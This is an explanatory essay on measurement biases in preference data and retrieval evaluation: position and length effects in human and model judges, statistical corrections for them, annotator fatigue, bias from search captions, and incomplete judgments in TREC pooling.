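Annotators are least likely to read both responses in full when one is long. Suppose the second response is long and better, and careful readers would choose it 70% of the time. If three annotators in ten only skim it, miss what makes it better, and choose it 20% of the time, it wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 55% of comparisons.

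Examination matters here too, but click propensities still don't fit. A search result that nobody looks at gets no clicks, whereas a skimmed response sometimes wins because the annotator has to choose something. Dividing the response's 55% win rate by the 70% of annotators who read carefully gives 79%, which is too high. The developer would first have to subtract the six percentage points that came from skimmers, as the affine correction for clicks subtracts mistaken clicks. The correct rate is then (0.55 − 0.06)/0.7 = 70%. But the developer would need to know how many annotators skimmed and how they chose, and both probably vary with response length.

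Swapping the responses would help diagnose the problem. If people skim whatever comes second, the long response will win more often when it comes first. If they skim the long response wherever it appears, it will win 55% of the time in both orders, and correcting for order won't help.

Timing records can also reveal skimming. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report that annotators spent 12 minutes on each pair in *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark of 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. That time included checking facts and writing five short explanations, but it was ample for reading both responses, which averaged about 220 words. An annotator who finished in 20 seconds would not have had time to read them both.

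### Adding order to the Bradley-Terry model

If annotators do read both responses, one extra number can describe a constant order effect:

P(first chosen) = sigmoid(r1 − r2 + d)

Here r1 and r2 are the scores of the first and second responses. A positive d favours the first position, and a negative d favours the second. Cai and colleagues trace this extension of the Bradley-Terry model to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. The extension multiplies the first item's strength by a constant, e^d.

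In HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, annotators chose between two responses and said how much better the winner was. The second response won 41.6% of pairs and the first won 36.5%. In the remaining pairs, the average preference rounded to zero. If the two slots held equally good responses, d would be about log(36.5/41.6), or −0.13. The table shows how often a response that scores 1 higher than the other would win with this value of d.

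| Where the better response appears | It wins |
|---|---|
| Always first | 70.5% |
| Always second | 75.6% |
| In random order | 73.0% |
| No order effect | 73.1% |

Random order nearly cancels the effect. A reward model trained on the randomly ordered labels would learn a gap of 0.996 instead of 1.

Giving each model a fixed slot is much worse. Suppose models X and Y are equally good, but X's responses always come first and Y's always second. Y wins 53.3% of comparisons, and a reward model that can tell their styles apart learns to score Y's responses 0.13 higher. As with other directed errors, collecting more pairs won't correct this, and training amplifies it. In the idealised formula for optimising against a reward score, a model that starts out equally likely to write in either style ends up writing in Y's style 79% of the time at β = 10.

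### What human data can show

The HelpSteer2 totals don't establish that d is −0.13. Wang and colleagues suggest that the response that annotators read last may have made a stronger impression, but also that stronger models may have filled the second slot more often. If responses in the second slot were 0.13 better on average, the totals would look much the same without an order effect.

Other details of the data fit both explanations. The second response also had the higher helpfulness rating in 39.3% of pairs, compared with 33.9% for the first. That could reflect better responses or an order effect on the ratings, since annotators saw both responses when rating them. Most of the gap in preferences came from close calls. Annotators judged the second response "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. Either a small order effect or a small difference in quality would mainly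 change close calls.

The newer PRIMEAPE data show the opposite tendency. On four of the five criteria, annotators chose response A over response B in 58 to 64% of the judgments that weren't ties. If this were entirely an order effect, d would be between 0.32 and 0.58. But five different models wrote the responses, so these figures also depend on which models wrote response A.

Two other human comparisons can't be used to measure order effects in people. In *PerSo* (2026), where people and models chose between two persuaders, the correct answer came second in most of the examples that people saw. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports that people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time, but the researchers used existing human labels and shuffled the responses afterwards. Shuffling would have produced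 50% even if every annotator had always picked the first response.

A clean test would randomise the order of the responses before people judge them and count how often people prefer the first one. An 80% chance of detecting a d of −0.13 would require about 1,800 comparisons, or more if many pairs had a clear winner. HelpSteer2-Preference has over 7,000 pairs, which would have been more than enough if the order had been randomised.

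### Model judges

Language models that judge responses are easier to test than people, because a developer can show them the same pair in both orders and they won't remember seeing it before. Wedgwood and colleagues gave three models from late 2025 a total of 27,734 pairs in random order. They had removed prompts with objectively correct answers, so many of the choices were matters of taste.

| Judge | Chose the second response | Implied d |
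|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | −0.46 |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.1% | −0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.1% | −0.08 |

The implied values are calculated as if every pair were evenly matched. Pairs with a clear winner reduce the effect of order on these percentages, so the true values are probably further from zero.

Mikhailov and colleagues showed pairs of responses to twelve judges in both orders and found that the judges tended to favor the response shown first. They picked the first slot both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot both times in 4.2%. In those cases, swapping the order changed which response they preferred.

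Model judges differ widely in which position they favour and how strongly. In *PerSo*, where the order was random, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, while the other three chose the second option between 60% and 65.5% of the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses 27 runs in which mostly older models chose between two texts. GPT-3.5 picked the first text only 10.9% of the time when judging film summaries, and Llama 3.1 70B picked it 92.3% of the time when judging product descriptions. In the median run, order decided 40% of the items.

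An early study, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), suggested that larger models are less affected by order. It used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 to label summaries. The largest picked the same slot in both orders for 18% of pairs, the middle one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In those cases, the largest model nearly always favoured the first slot and the two smaller ones the second. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a newer and more capable model can still clearly prefer one slot, so developers need to measure this preference in each judge on the task it will perform.

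Order can also distort tests of a judge's accuracy. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator whose accuracy was first reported as 94.9%. The test had always put the reply people preferred in first position. When the researchers swapped the replies, the evaluator chose whichever came first in 75.8% of pairs. If the order had been random, its accuracy would have been 57.1%.

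The two accuracy figures are consistent. If the evaluator was right in about 79% of the pairs where order didn't decide the answer, it would score 75.8% + 0.79 × 24.2%, or about 95%, on the fixed-order test. With random order, it would get only half of the 75.8% right, for a total of about 57%.

A judge can also favour the second response. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a model judge agreed with people 63.03% of the time when the response they had chosen came first, and 69.30% when it came second. If people and the judge favour the same position and see the responses in the same order, some of their agreement will come from this shared bias.

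### Separating order from quality

One display order isn't enough to separate the two effects for a single pair. If a judge chooses A 80% of the time when A comes first, A may be much better or the judge may favour the first slot. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that the probabilities from both orders settle the question, provided that order adds the same amount each time. Let g be A's score minus B's. Then

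log-odds of choosing A when A is first = g + d
log-odds of choosing A when A is second = g − d

The average of the two log-odds is g, and half their difference is d. If A wins 80% of the time when shown first and 60% when shown second, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so g is 0.90 and d is 0.49. Without an order effect, A would win 71% of the time. The same calculation on the overall agreement rates in *Direct Advantage Regression* gives a d of about −0.14, which is rough because those rates average over many different pairs.

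A developer can't observe these probabilities when the judge gives one fixed verdict in each order, but can still estimate d by combining verdicts from many pairs or by sampling several verdicts for each pair.

Cai and colleagues show that no pair has to appear in both orders if the comparisons form a suitable loop. Suppose that a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The three log-odds are

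(a − b + d) + (b − c + d) + (c − a + d) = 3d.

Around a loop of comparisons, the scores cancel and leave only the order effect, d. Loops don't help when each model has a fixed slot. If models X and Y always come first and models Z and W always come second, any loop adds and subtracts d equally often. The estimated scores for Z and W could then include the second slot's advantage, and more data collected this way would not correct the error.

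A typical preference dataset has only two responses per prompt, so preferences between individual responses cannot form loops. But if the order was random, the response shown first should win half the time, and a departure from half indicates an order effect.

Cai and colleagues tested a nearly fixed order by swapping only 5% of the comparisons for five order-sensitive judges. A model that ignored order and treated the judges as one became much worse at predicting people's choices, whereas models with an order term remained stable. Their method gives each model judge its own d but includes no order term for people, so it can't remove any preference for one slot from the human labels it treats as the target.

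### Averaging both orders

The simplest correction is to average a judge's answers from the two orders, as Lee and colleagues did with PaLM 2's probabilities. This gives neither position an advantage, but it pulls the results towards 50%, so a judge that always picks the first response ends up with a tie on every pair.

Averaging the results from the two orders does little harm when the order effect, d, is small. When d is 2, a true gap of 1 between two responses' scores shrinks to 0.45, and a true gap of 2 shrinks to 1.05. Two gaps of 1 should add up to a gap of 2, but 0.45 + 0.45 is 0.90 rather than 1.05, so the averaged results no longer fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate the scores and d together and read the ranking from the scores.

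Removing an order effect doesn't necessarily make a judge agree with people much more often. If a judge adds a bonus d to a response for its position and chooses the response with the higher total, order changes its verdict only on pairs whose quality gap is smaller than d. When d is 0.13, these pairs are near-ties, on which people may also disagree with each other, but when d is 2, they could be most of the dataset.

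The closest experiment, in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), varied the order in which the prompt listed the possible scores, rather than the order of two responses. Six models scored one text at a time on a written scale. Some favoured scores near the top of the list and others favoured scores near the bottom. The researchers compared ten judgments with balanced orders, ten with random orders and ten with the usual order.

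Balanced orders agreed significantly better with human ratings than the usual order in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and never significantly worse. Xu and colleagues conclude that balancing helps mainly when the bias is strong. But the link between bias and improvement is fairly loose, because one of the eight improvements came from GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased model, when it scored news summaries. Its correlation with human ratings rose by 0.018, compared with 0.083 for the smaller and more biased GPT-OSS-20B.

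Random orders did about as well as exactly balanced ones. For the models that benefited, three different orders gave about two thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%. Telling the models to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

### Earlier items and tired annotators

The order of items across a session can also affect judgments. An annotator may use an earlier item as a reference point, which psychologists call anchoring. The annotator's standard for a given grade may also shift, or they may tire and become less careful.

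Such changes directly affect grades. An assessor who has just read twenty useless documents may call a mediocre one relevant. Scholer and colleagues found that assessors contradicted themselves more often on duplicates that were further apart, which either such a shift or forgetting could explain.

Comparisons should be less vulnerable to a general shift in strictness. If an annotator becomes stricter and takes t points off every response, the difference between two responses stays the same, because (r1 − t) − (r2 − t) = r1 − r2. This protection is inferred from the model, and it doesn't cover every case. If annotators can choose "tie" or "much better", they must decide how large a difference each label requires, and that threshold can move. Their priorities can also change. After an hour of distressing messages, an annotator comparing the two answers to the borrower who missed three loan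 repayments may value kindness more than before, which helps the kind response and not the complete one.

Fatigue could shrink score gaps, as random label flips do, if tired annotators choose more randomly. It could also make the order effect grow during the session if they start to skim the second response. A developer who randomises the order could check for this growth by estimating d separately for the first and last hours of each shift.

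*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* builds on the idea of changing priorities to propose an audit. It suggests that annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that immediately validate feelings, mirror the user's emotions and delay practical advice. If a share f of labels comes from annotators in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing such a response by δ, the overall rate rises by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, an even preference becomes 53%, which gives a score gap of 0.12. That is close to the size of the illustrative order effect, but randomising the slots wouldn't cancel it, because it favours the same kind of response in either slot.

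Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. In the paper's example, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 each give one label, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1. This is equivalent to having about 48 independent annotators (1,000 divided by 1 + 199 × 0.1). The inputs are illustrative because nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference annotators.

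The paper doesn't measure any change in preference labels. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers repeatedly see violent and abusive material. It predicts, among other things, that annotators' preference for validating responses grows with their total exposure to distressing content. Only organisations with records for each annotator can check this. Labels that stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and guidelines, would count against the hypothesis.

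The proposed pilot study would measure the emotional style of three versions of Tulu 3, an openly released model, on 200 prompts. It could show whether the measurements work, but not whether annotators' condition caused any difference. Controlled studies comparing annotators under neutral and stressful conditions would test this more directly, though according to the paper they would need ethical review.

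### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Extra labels | What it fixes or reveals | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | None | Stops a slot preference from favouring one model or style | Order still decides some individual labels |
| Both orders | Twice as many | Shows which verdicts depend on order | A person may remember the pair |
| Estimating d | None, if the order varied and the dataset records it | Corrects scores for the average effect | Pairs may differ in how much order matters |
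| Repeating items later | A few per cent | Reveals drift, carelessness and unsettled opinions | Can't separate these without further tests |

Random order is the obvious starting point for human labels. It takes no extra work, and if d is near −0.13, it leaves almost no distortion in the average. When several people judge each pair, half can see one order and half the other, so nobody has to judge the same pair twice.

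Randomizing the order works less well when a strongly biased model judge gives only one verdict per pair. It prevents either position from having a consistent advantage, but many labels will still depend on which response happened to come first. Calling the judge again with the responses swapped identifies those labels. The developer can then average the two answers or treat the pair as a tie. Discarding every pair whose verdict changes would remove about 19% of the comparisons in PRIMEAPE, and probably most of the close ones. Developers who train their own judge can include each pair in the training data once in each order, with the label adjusted to match, as Wang and colleagues did for one of their judges.

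Researchers can estimate d later only if the dataset records which response came first. That information is lost when a dataset stores only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

Repeated items can test for both order effects and drift if half of the repeats keep the original order and half swap it. Suppose annotators choose the same response again in 80% of the unswapped repeats and 74% of the swapped ones. Drift, carelessness and unsettled opinions account for the 20% of unswapped repeats in which the choice changed, and order accounts for the six-point difference. But with 500 repeats, the margin of error on that difference is about seven points. Counting how often annotators choose the first response shown across 10,000 randomly ordered labels has a margin of about one point and needs no repeats.

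## Length, formatting and attractive summaries

Random order doesn't cancel a preference for long responses, because a response is equally long in either slot. Search results have a similar problem. A result keeps its title when it moves from rank 1 to rank 5, so correcting clicks for rank leaves the title's appeal in the data. Presentation bias is the effect of how an item looks on whether people choose it, apart from its content. (Some search researchers, including Chapelle and Zhang, use the term for the effect of rank.)

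### Bold titles and alarming words

Search users choose between results based on their captions, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. Search engines often show the words of the query in bold, so a title that repeats the query stands out.

In 2010, Yue, Patel and Roehrig studied whether bold words attract clicks on Google. *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010), a blog post about their paper, describes A/B tests of how bold words in titles and extracts changed click rates. In *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search*, White and Horvitz (2013) report that the three researchers found substantial evidence of a bias towards results with more bold words in their titles.

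A title that matches the query is also more likely to belong to a relevant page, so only the clicks that the page's relevance doesn't explain count as bias. Suppose two equally relevant results appear equally often at the same rank, but users click the one with a plain title in 20% of searches and the one with a bold title in 25%. Counting each click on the bold title as 0.8 of a click makes the two rates equal. As with clicks at the top rank, a single weight works only if the bold title raises clicks by the same proportion for relevant and irrelevant pages.

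White and Horvitz studied a more serious case, in which people search for the cause of a symptom. Users were significantly more likely to click on captions with phrases such as "heart attack" or "medical emergency", whatever the result's rank. If the search engine learns from these clicks, it moves the alarming results up, where they get still more clicks. White and Horvitz found such captions near the top of the rankings and attributed much of the promotion to clicks, because the captions often didn't match the pages' content. The order can mislead people. In an earlier survey, about a quarter of searchers had read a list of results for a symptom as a ranking of diseases by likelihood.

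One proposal is to give less weight to clicks that seem driven by anxiety. A developer would have to apply this carefully, because someone with chest pain may need to see the words "medical emergency".

Length mattered in search captions too. In *The Influence of Caption Features on Clickthrough Patterns in Web Search*, Clarke, Agichtein and colleagues (2007) looked for pairs in which a result got more clicks than the one above it. The lower result was especially likely to have an extract of over 100 characters where the upper one had fewer than 25. An extract that short contains very little information, so users may have had good reason to prefer the longer one. White and Horvitz also cite an experiment by Cutrell and Guan that varied the length of the extracts. Longer extracts helped people looking for information and hindered those looking for a particular site.

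### How much people and models favour length

Human preference for length can be weak. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, examined HH-RLHF, the dataset from Wu's label-flipping experiments. Chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. Both averages seem to include the conversation before the response. Because that text is the same for both, it doesn't change the difference, but it makes it look smaller as a percentage.

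The average difference in length between preferred and rejected responses doesn't show how often the longer response won. If preferred responses were three words longer on average and the two responses in every pair differed by 50 words, the longer one would have won about 53% of the time. If they differed by 20 words, it would have won about 57%. Opposite effects could also offset each other in the average, with longer responses winning on some kinds of prompt and losing on others.

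Another of Oprea and Bâra's results may support this. Giving their best reward model the length of each response as a separate input raised its accuracy from 72% to 75%, even though length alone hardly predicted people's choices. They suggest that features with weak effects can become useful in combination. For example, people might prefer longer explanations but shorter refusals.

Tone mattered even less in the same data. The correlation with a response being chosen was 0.017 for positive sentiment and −0.007 for politeness markers. Neither sentiment nor politeness markers show whether a response endorses a user's mistake, so these results don't contradict Shapira and colleagues' evidence that some reward models favour agreement.

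Model judges can have different preferences from people. Wedgwood and colleagues looked for features that predicted the choices of their three model judges, then compared how each feature affected the judges' and people's choices after allowing for length. Both groups preferred responses about emotions and empathy to responses about personal growth and resilience, but the preference was at least seven percentage points stronger among the models. The models also favoured concrete structures and measurable processes, whereas people tended to favour flexibility and uncertainty.

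The three judges agreed with each other on about 82% of pairs and with people on 68 to 70.5%. A majority vote of several models would therefore preserve many of the preferences that people don't share. GPT-5.1 also chose responses from OpenAI's own models 12 percentage points more often than people did.

Wedgwood and colleagues found the largest difference over length in academic advice from Reddit, where people preferred concise, informal comments and GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones. But on their Reddit data, which also included legal advice, the model agreed with people only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. This could reflect a real difference in taste, or the Reddit labels could have been reversed by mistake. If they were reversed, the true agreement would be about 70%, as in the main dataset, and people would have preferred the longer comments. Until someone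 checks the labels, the Reddit result is weak evidence about human taste.

Concern about model judges and length predates these measurements. Wedgwood and colleagues credit Zheng and colleagues with the first study of "verbosity bias", in 2023. A preference for length evidently varies with the judge and the kind of request, as an order effect does.

### Predicting the result at equal length

The main correction estimates the effect of length from the comparisons themselves. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model, much like the term for order:

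P(A beats B) = sigmoid(sA − sB + γ × x)

Here sA and sB are the scores of two language models, x is the length of A's response minus the length of B's, and γ is the effect of one unit of extra length. The correction takes three steps:

1. Record x for every comparison. A developer who also wants to correct for formatting can record the differences in the number of headings, list items and bold phrases, each with its own γ.
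2. Fit the scores and the effects of style together, so that the formula predicts the recorded wins and losses as well as possible.
3. Set every style difference to zero and predict who would win.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that uses a model as the judge, takes this approach. So does the style-control option on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares models.

Suppose that models P and Q answer the same 1,000 prompts and that P usually writes 200 words more.

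| P's response | Comparisons | P wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words longer | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| Same length | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 200 words shorter | 100 | 31 | 31% |
| All | 1,000 | 556 | 56% |

P ranks first on the raw results. In log-odds, the three win rates are 0.41, −0.20 and −0.80, so each extra 200 words adds about 0.6 to the log-odds of winning. The fitted model gives P a score 0.2 below Q's and predicts that P would win 45% of comparisons at equal length, so Q ranks first after the adjustment.

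The adjusted figure of 45% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, compared with about three for the raw 56%, because only a fifth of the comparisons show what happens when P isn't longer. If P always wrote exactly 200 words more than Q, the data from these two models could not separate P's quality from the effect of length. Separating them would require comparisons with other models or an assumption about γ.

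Wedgwood and colleagues use a variant of this method to measure the effect of a feature such as empathy:

P(first response wins) = sigmoid(α + β × D + γ × x)

D is 1 if the first response shows more of the feature and 0 if the second does. After fitting the formula, they calculate each pair's win probability with D set to 1 and again with D set to 0, keeping the difference in length unchanged. They then average the difference between the two probabilities over all pairs. The result depends on how evenly matched the responses in each pair are. If β is 0.4, changing D from 0 to 1 can raise a win probability from 45% to 55%, but if length already strongly favors the first response, it might only raise it from 86% to 90%.

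Oprea and Bâra included length in their model to improve its predictions of people's choices. The model's score still includes length, so training against that score could reward it. To remove this bias from a reward model, a developer would fit the length term during training and drop it when scoring new responses. This may remove only part of the effect, because a reward model can infer the length from the response itself. In Oprea and Bâra's model, the effect of length can also vary with the content, so dropping a single term would not remove all of it.

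### When the extra words are the better part

Correcting for length assumes that length is separate from quality, but a response is often longer because it contains more. In the example, P's extra 200 words might be examples and warnings that users need. The 45% would then be a prediction about a version of P that left them out.

Oprea and Bâra print a pair from HH-RLHF that shows the problem. A user says that they feel much better when they get drunk. In the rejected response, which is 20 words long, the assistant says it is glad that the user enjoys drinking and asks how they feel without alcohol. The chosen response is 50 words long, and most of the additional text suggests other ways to handle stress, such as deep breaths and mindfulness. An annotator who chose it for that advice would also have chosen the longer response.

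To see what the correction does in such cases, suppose someone asks how to remove mould from bathroom grout. A short answer says to apply diluted bleach, scrub and rinse. Two other answers give the same instructions but are each 40 words longer. One is padded with a compliment on the question and a closing summary. The other warns the user never to mix bleach with vinegar or ammonia, because the mixture gives off toxic gas.

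Suppose that annotators' taste for length adds 0.2 to the score of any longer answer and that a needed warning adds another 1.0. If half of the longer answers are padded and half contain a needed warning, longer answers beat short ones 66% of the time. In a model with no term for warnings, the whole advantage would appear as an effect of length, 0.66 for 40 words.

| Answer compared with the short one | Raw win rate | After subtracting 0.66 | With only the taste for length removed |
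|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 55% | 39% | 50% |
| With the warning | 77% | 63% | 73% |

For both answers, the raw win rate is closer to the right figure than the corrected one. The correction penalises the padded answer too heavily and takes away part of the credit the other earned for its warning. If nearly all the longer answers in the data were padded, the estimated effect would be close to 0.2 and the correction would work for both. The correction's accuracy therefore depends on why the longer answers are longer, which can't be determined from word counts.

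A developer can reduce the problem by also measuring content. If someone marks which answers contain the warning, the model can estimate separate effects of 0.2 for length and 1.0 for the warning. Separate ratings for correctness and completeness, like those in HelpSteer2, could serve the same purpose on a larger scale. But annotators may also give longer answers higher marks for completeness, and the ratings would then contain the length bias they were meant to remove.

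The choice between raw and length-adjusted results also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a model to use as it is may want the raw result, since users will read its answers at their actual length. The adjusted result is more useful to a developer who suspects that a model has gained wins by padding its answers.

### Editing only the format

An experiment can avoid some of these assumptions by changing the presentation but not the content. *Summary Attributes and Perceived Search Quality* did this for search captions. Editors wrote several summaries of a search result that differed in only one attribute and appeared under the same title. Each participant read a description of a search situation and a query, saw one of the summaries and answered questions about it.

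For language models, a developer could add headings to a response without changing its sentences, then randomly choose which version each annotator compares with a rival response. Any difference in win rate beyond chance would then come from the headings. The regression can't guarantee that the effect it estimates comes from headings, because models that use many headings may also write better answers, and the fitted scores account only for each model's average quality.

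Formatting is easier to isolate than length. An editor can remove headings and bold type without changing a word, but lengthening a response means adding something to it, so padding and warnings need separate experiments. In the grout example, comparing the short answer with the padded one would give the 0.2 directly, and subtracting that from both longer answers would produce the correct figures in the last column. It would take about 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 55% and 50%. If a language model does the editing, someone has to check that it hasn't dropped or added any facts.

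These experiments measure the effect of one particular edit for the prompts and annotators tested. The regression instead tries to predict how whole models would rank if they all wrote in the same style. A developer could combine the two by estimating the effect of padding from edited responses and using that value for γ when fitting the models' scores. This would work only if the edits resembled the differences between real responses.

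Even a well-run preference experiment can't show whether a format's effect is a bias. If a version with headings wins 58% of the time against the same text without them, annotators may have been impressed by its appearance, or they may have found the instructions easier to follow. Cutrell and Guan measured how well people completed search tasks, which offers a way to tell these explanations apart. A developer could likewise give readers the grout answer with or without headings and ask them which cleaning products they must not combine. If more readers of the formatted version answered correctly, at least part of its advantage would be deserved.

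## What pooling leaves unjudged

In the TREC-8 collection, assessors judged about one in 300 of the possible pairs of topic and document. Most measures treat unjudged documents as not relevant, so a search system gets no credit for finding good documents that nobody judged. Preference data has gaps too, because annotators compare only a few of the responses a model could write.

### How a pool forms

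A run at TREC lists up to 1,000 documents per topic. To form the pool, the organisers choose some of the runs and take the top documents from each, often 100. They merge these lists, remove duplicates and sort the documents by identifier, so that assessors can't tell which system ranked a document highly.

For TREC-8, the organisers pooled the top 100 documents for each topic from 71 of the 129 runs. Without any overlap, each topic would have had 7,100 documents to judge. The average was about 1,740, because the runs returned many of the same documents.

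Pooling assumes that the pool contains most of the relevant documents and that those it contains are a fair sample of all the relevant ones. The second assumption matters more for comparing systems. Suppose a topic has 100 relevant documents, the pool contains 60 of them, and two systems each return 50 relevant documents. If the 60 are a random sample, each system gets credit for about 30. If the pool favours the kind of document that the first system returns, the first might get credit for 40 and the second for 20.

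Zobel examined both assumptions on TREC's early collections in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998). He concluded that many relevant documents were probably still missing from the judgments, which made recall look too high, but that comparisons between systems seemed reliable. According to NIST's summary of his study, the additional relevant documents were spread roughly evenly across systems, though not across topics.

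### Leaving out one run's finds

Zobel also measured how much a run's score depends on its having been in the pool. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, call his method the "leave out uniques" test:

1. Find the relevant documents that only one run contributed to the pool.
2. Delete them from the judgments, as if that run had never taken part.
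3. Score the run again and record the change.
4. Repeat for every pooled run and average the changes.

Suppose a topic has four known relevant documents and a run returns three of them, at ranks 1, 2 and 4. Its average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/4, or 0.69. If no other run found the document at rank 2, deleting it from the set of known relevant documents leaves three, and the score falls to (1 + 2/4)/3, or 0.50.

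Early tests found much smaller changes. Zobel reported average score changes of 0.5% for TREC-5 and 2.2% for TREC-3. Because runs from the same group tend to overlap, a stricter version of the test removes every document that only one group's runs found. Even this changed scores for TREC-8 by only 0.8%. Researchers considered these collections safe to reuse because replacing the assessors can change scores by as much. They were more cautious about two cross-language search collections, where the average changes were 6.3% and 8.0%.

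The test may not reveal a badly biased pool if all the pooled runs work in similar ways. Those runs fail to retrieve the same documents, and few documents are unique to any one run, so the average change can be small.

### The AQUAINT collection

In 2005, the test revealed a bias in a collection that NIST had expected to be sound. The AQUAINT collection contains about 1,033,000 news articles, roughly twice as many as the older collection that supplied its 50 topics. The organisers pooled the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs. Simulations on earlier collections had suggested that a depth of 50 was enough, and the runs were unusually varied.

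One run came from Sabir Research, Buckley's company. For each topic, its system took the 250 most frequent terms in the older collection's relevant documents and adjusted their weights to retrieve those documents as well as possible. Other systems relied more on the wording of the topic.

On the new articles, the Sabir run had a mean average precision of 0.266, slightly above the median of the pooled runs. But about 405 of the 2,750 documents it contributed were relevant and came from no other run. Without them, its score fell 24%, to 0.202. The next largest loss was 12%, for the top-scoring run, in which people had filtered the results by hand. No other run lost more than 8%. In earlier years, large numbers of unique relevant documents had come from runs with human help, not from automatic runs of middling quality.

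To see what the other 49 runs had missed, Buckley and colleagues computed the share of documents that contained each word in a topic's title, then averaged these shares over words and topics. If 80% of the documents contain one word of a two-word title and 60% contain the other, the topic scores 0.70.

| Documents | Average share containing a title word |
|---|---|
| Returned by the Sabir run | 0.39 |
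| Returned by the other runs | 0.60 |
| Relevant documents that only the Sabir run contributed | 0.53 |
| All known relevant documents in AQUAINT | 0.72 |
| All known relevant documents for the same topics in the older collection | 0.59 |

Search systems put documents with title words near the top. A larger collection has more of these documents, so they fill more of the ranks that enter the pool. In the older collection, title words and relevant documents had both become much less common by rank 55. In AQUAINT, both were still common at that rank, so many relevant documents with fewer title words probably lay below the cut-off. In AQUAINT, 17.4% of judged documents were relevant, compared with 5.5% in the older collection. The title-word figure was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 topics, so the problem wasn't limited to topics with many relevant documents.

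The two collections also had different assessors and somewhat different types of document, which could affect the title-word figure. On another shared set of topics, the figure was 0.85 for web pages and 0.69 for news, but when the researchers searched the web collection for missed relevant documents, they found less than one per topic. The 405 documents are stronger evidence of a slant because they show that relevant documents with fewer title words existed and that 49 varied runs had not contributed them.

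Buckley and colleagues suspect a worse slant in two TREC collections built on 25 million web pages. Title words were still very common at rank 100, with an average share of about 0.8, and the share was about 0.68 even at rank 1,000. The leave-out test shows little sign of this slant, with an average change of only 3.9% for the second collection. Most of the pooled runs had searched with the title words, so they probably missed the same documents.

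The resulting errors mostly hurt new systems. If a new method beats the published results on a biased collection, the improvement is probably real, but a method that falls short may still have found better documents that nobody judged.

### Neural rankers on old collections

This problem could easily affect neural rankers. They compare learned representations of texts, so they can match a document that shares few words with the query. Most older pools contain only results from other kinds of system.

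Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, simulated an old pool using runs from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. They built pools from the top ten results of half the traditional runs, then used these pools to rank the neural systems and the remaining traditional ones. They did the same with half the neural runs. The table shows the average Kendall's tau between these rankings and those from the full pools, with systems scored by nDCG over the top ten results.

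| Task and pool | Traditional systems | Neural systems | All systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, traditional pool | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Documents, neural pool | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Passages, traditional pool | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Passages, neural pool | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The traditional pools did even worse with mean reciprocal rank, which depends only on the position of the first relevant result. For neural systems, tau was −0.12 on documents and 0.00 on passages, no better than chance.

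Some of the difference probably comes from the number of runs. Each task had only 11 traditional runs but 26 or 27 neural ones, so the traditional pools drew on about half as many. The traditional pools also did no better than the neural pools at ranking other traditional systems, which would be surprising if system type explained the whole difference.

Voorhees and colleagues tested a real old collection, TREC-8, by having assessors judge more of its documents. They took the top 50 documents from three neural runs, two new runs based on BM25 (the traditional word-matching method) and 52 runs from 1999 that the original pool had left out. These included 3,842 unjudged documents, of which only 158 were relevant. Adding the new judgments barely changed the order of the 134 runs. Tau was 0.993 for mean average precision and 0.999 for precision over the top ten results.

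Results on single topics could change much more. On topic 432, where most automatic runs did very badly, one neural run rose 53 places after its average precision increased from 0.002 to 0.019. But no run gained more than 23 relevant documents across all 50 topics, which was too few to affect the averages much.

The neural systems were an easy test. The researchers had trained them on another collection and did not tune them for this one, and two of the three scored below plain BM25. The third only reordered BM25's results, so it could find only documents that BM25 had already retrieved. A stronger neural system might have found more unjudged relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter, because the system would also have to rank those documents above most of the known relevant ones on enough topics to change its average score.

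The researchers attribute the conflict with Yilmaz and colleagues' result to the quality of the pools. TREC-8's pool was ten times as deep and included manual runs, in which people helped with the search. Those runs alone contributed 1,131 of the 4,728 known relevant documents. When the researchers removed these documents and pooled the new runs instead, they recovered fewer than 100 of them.

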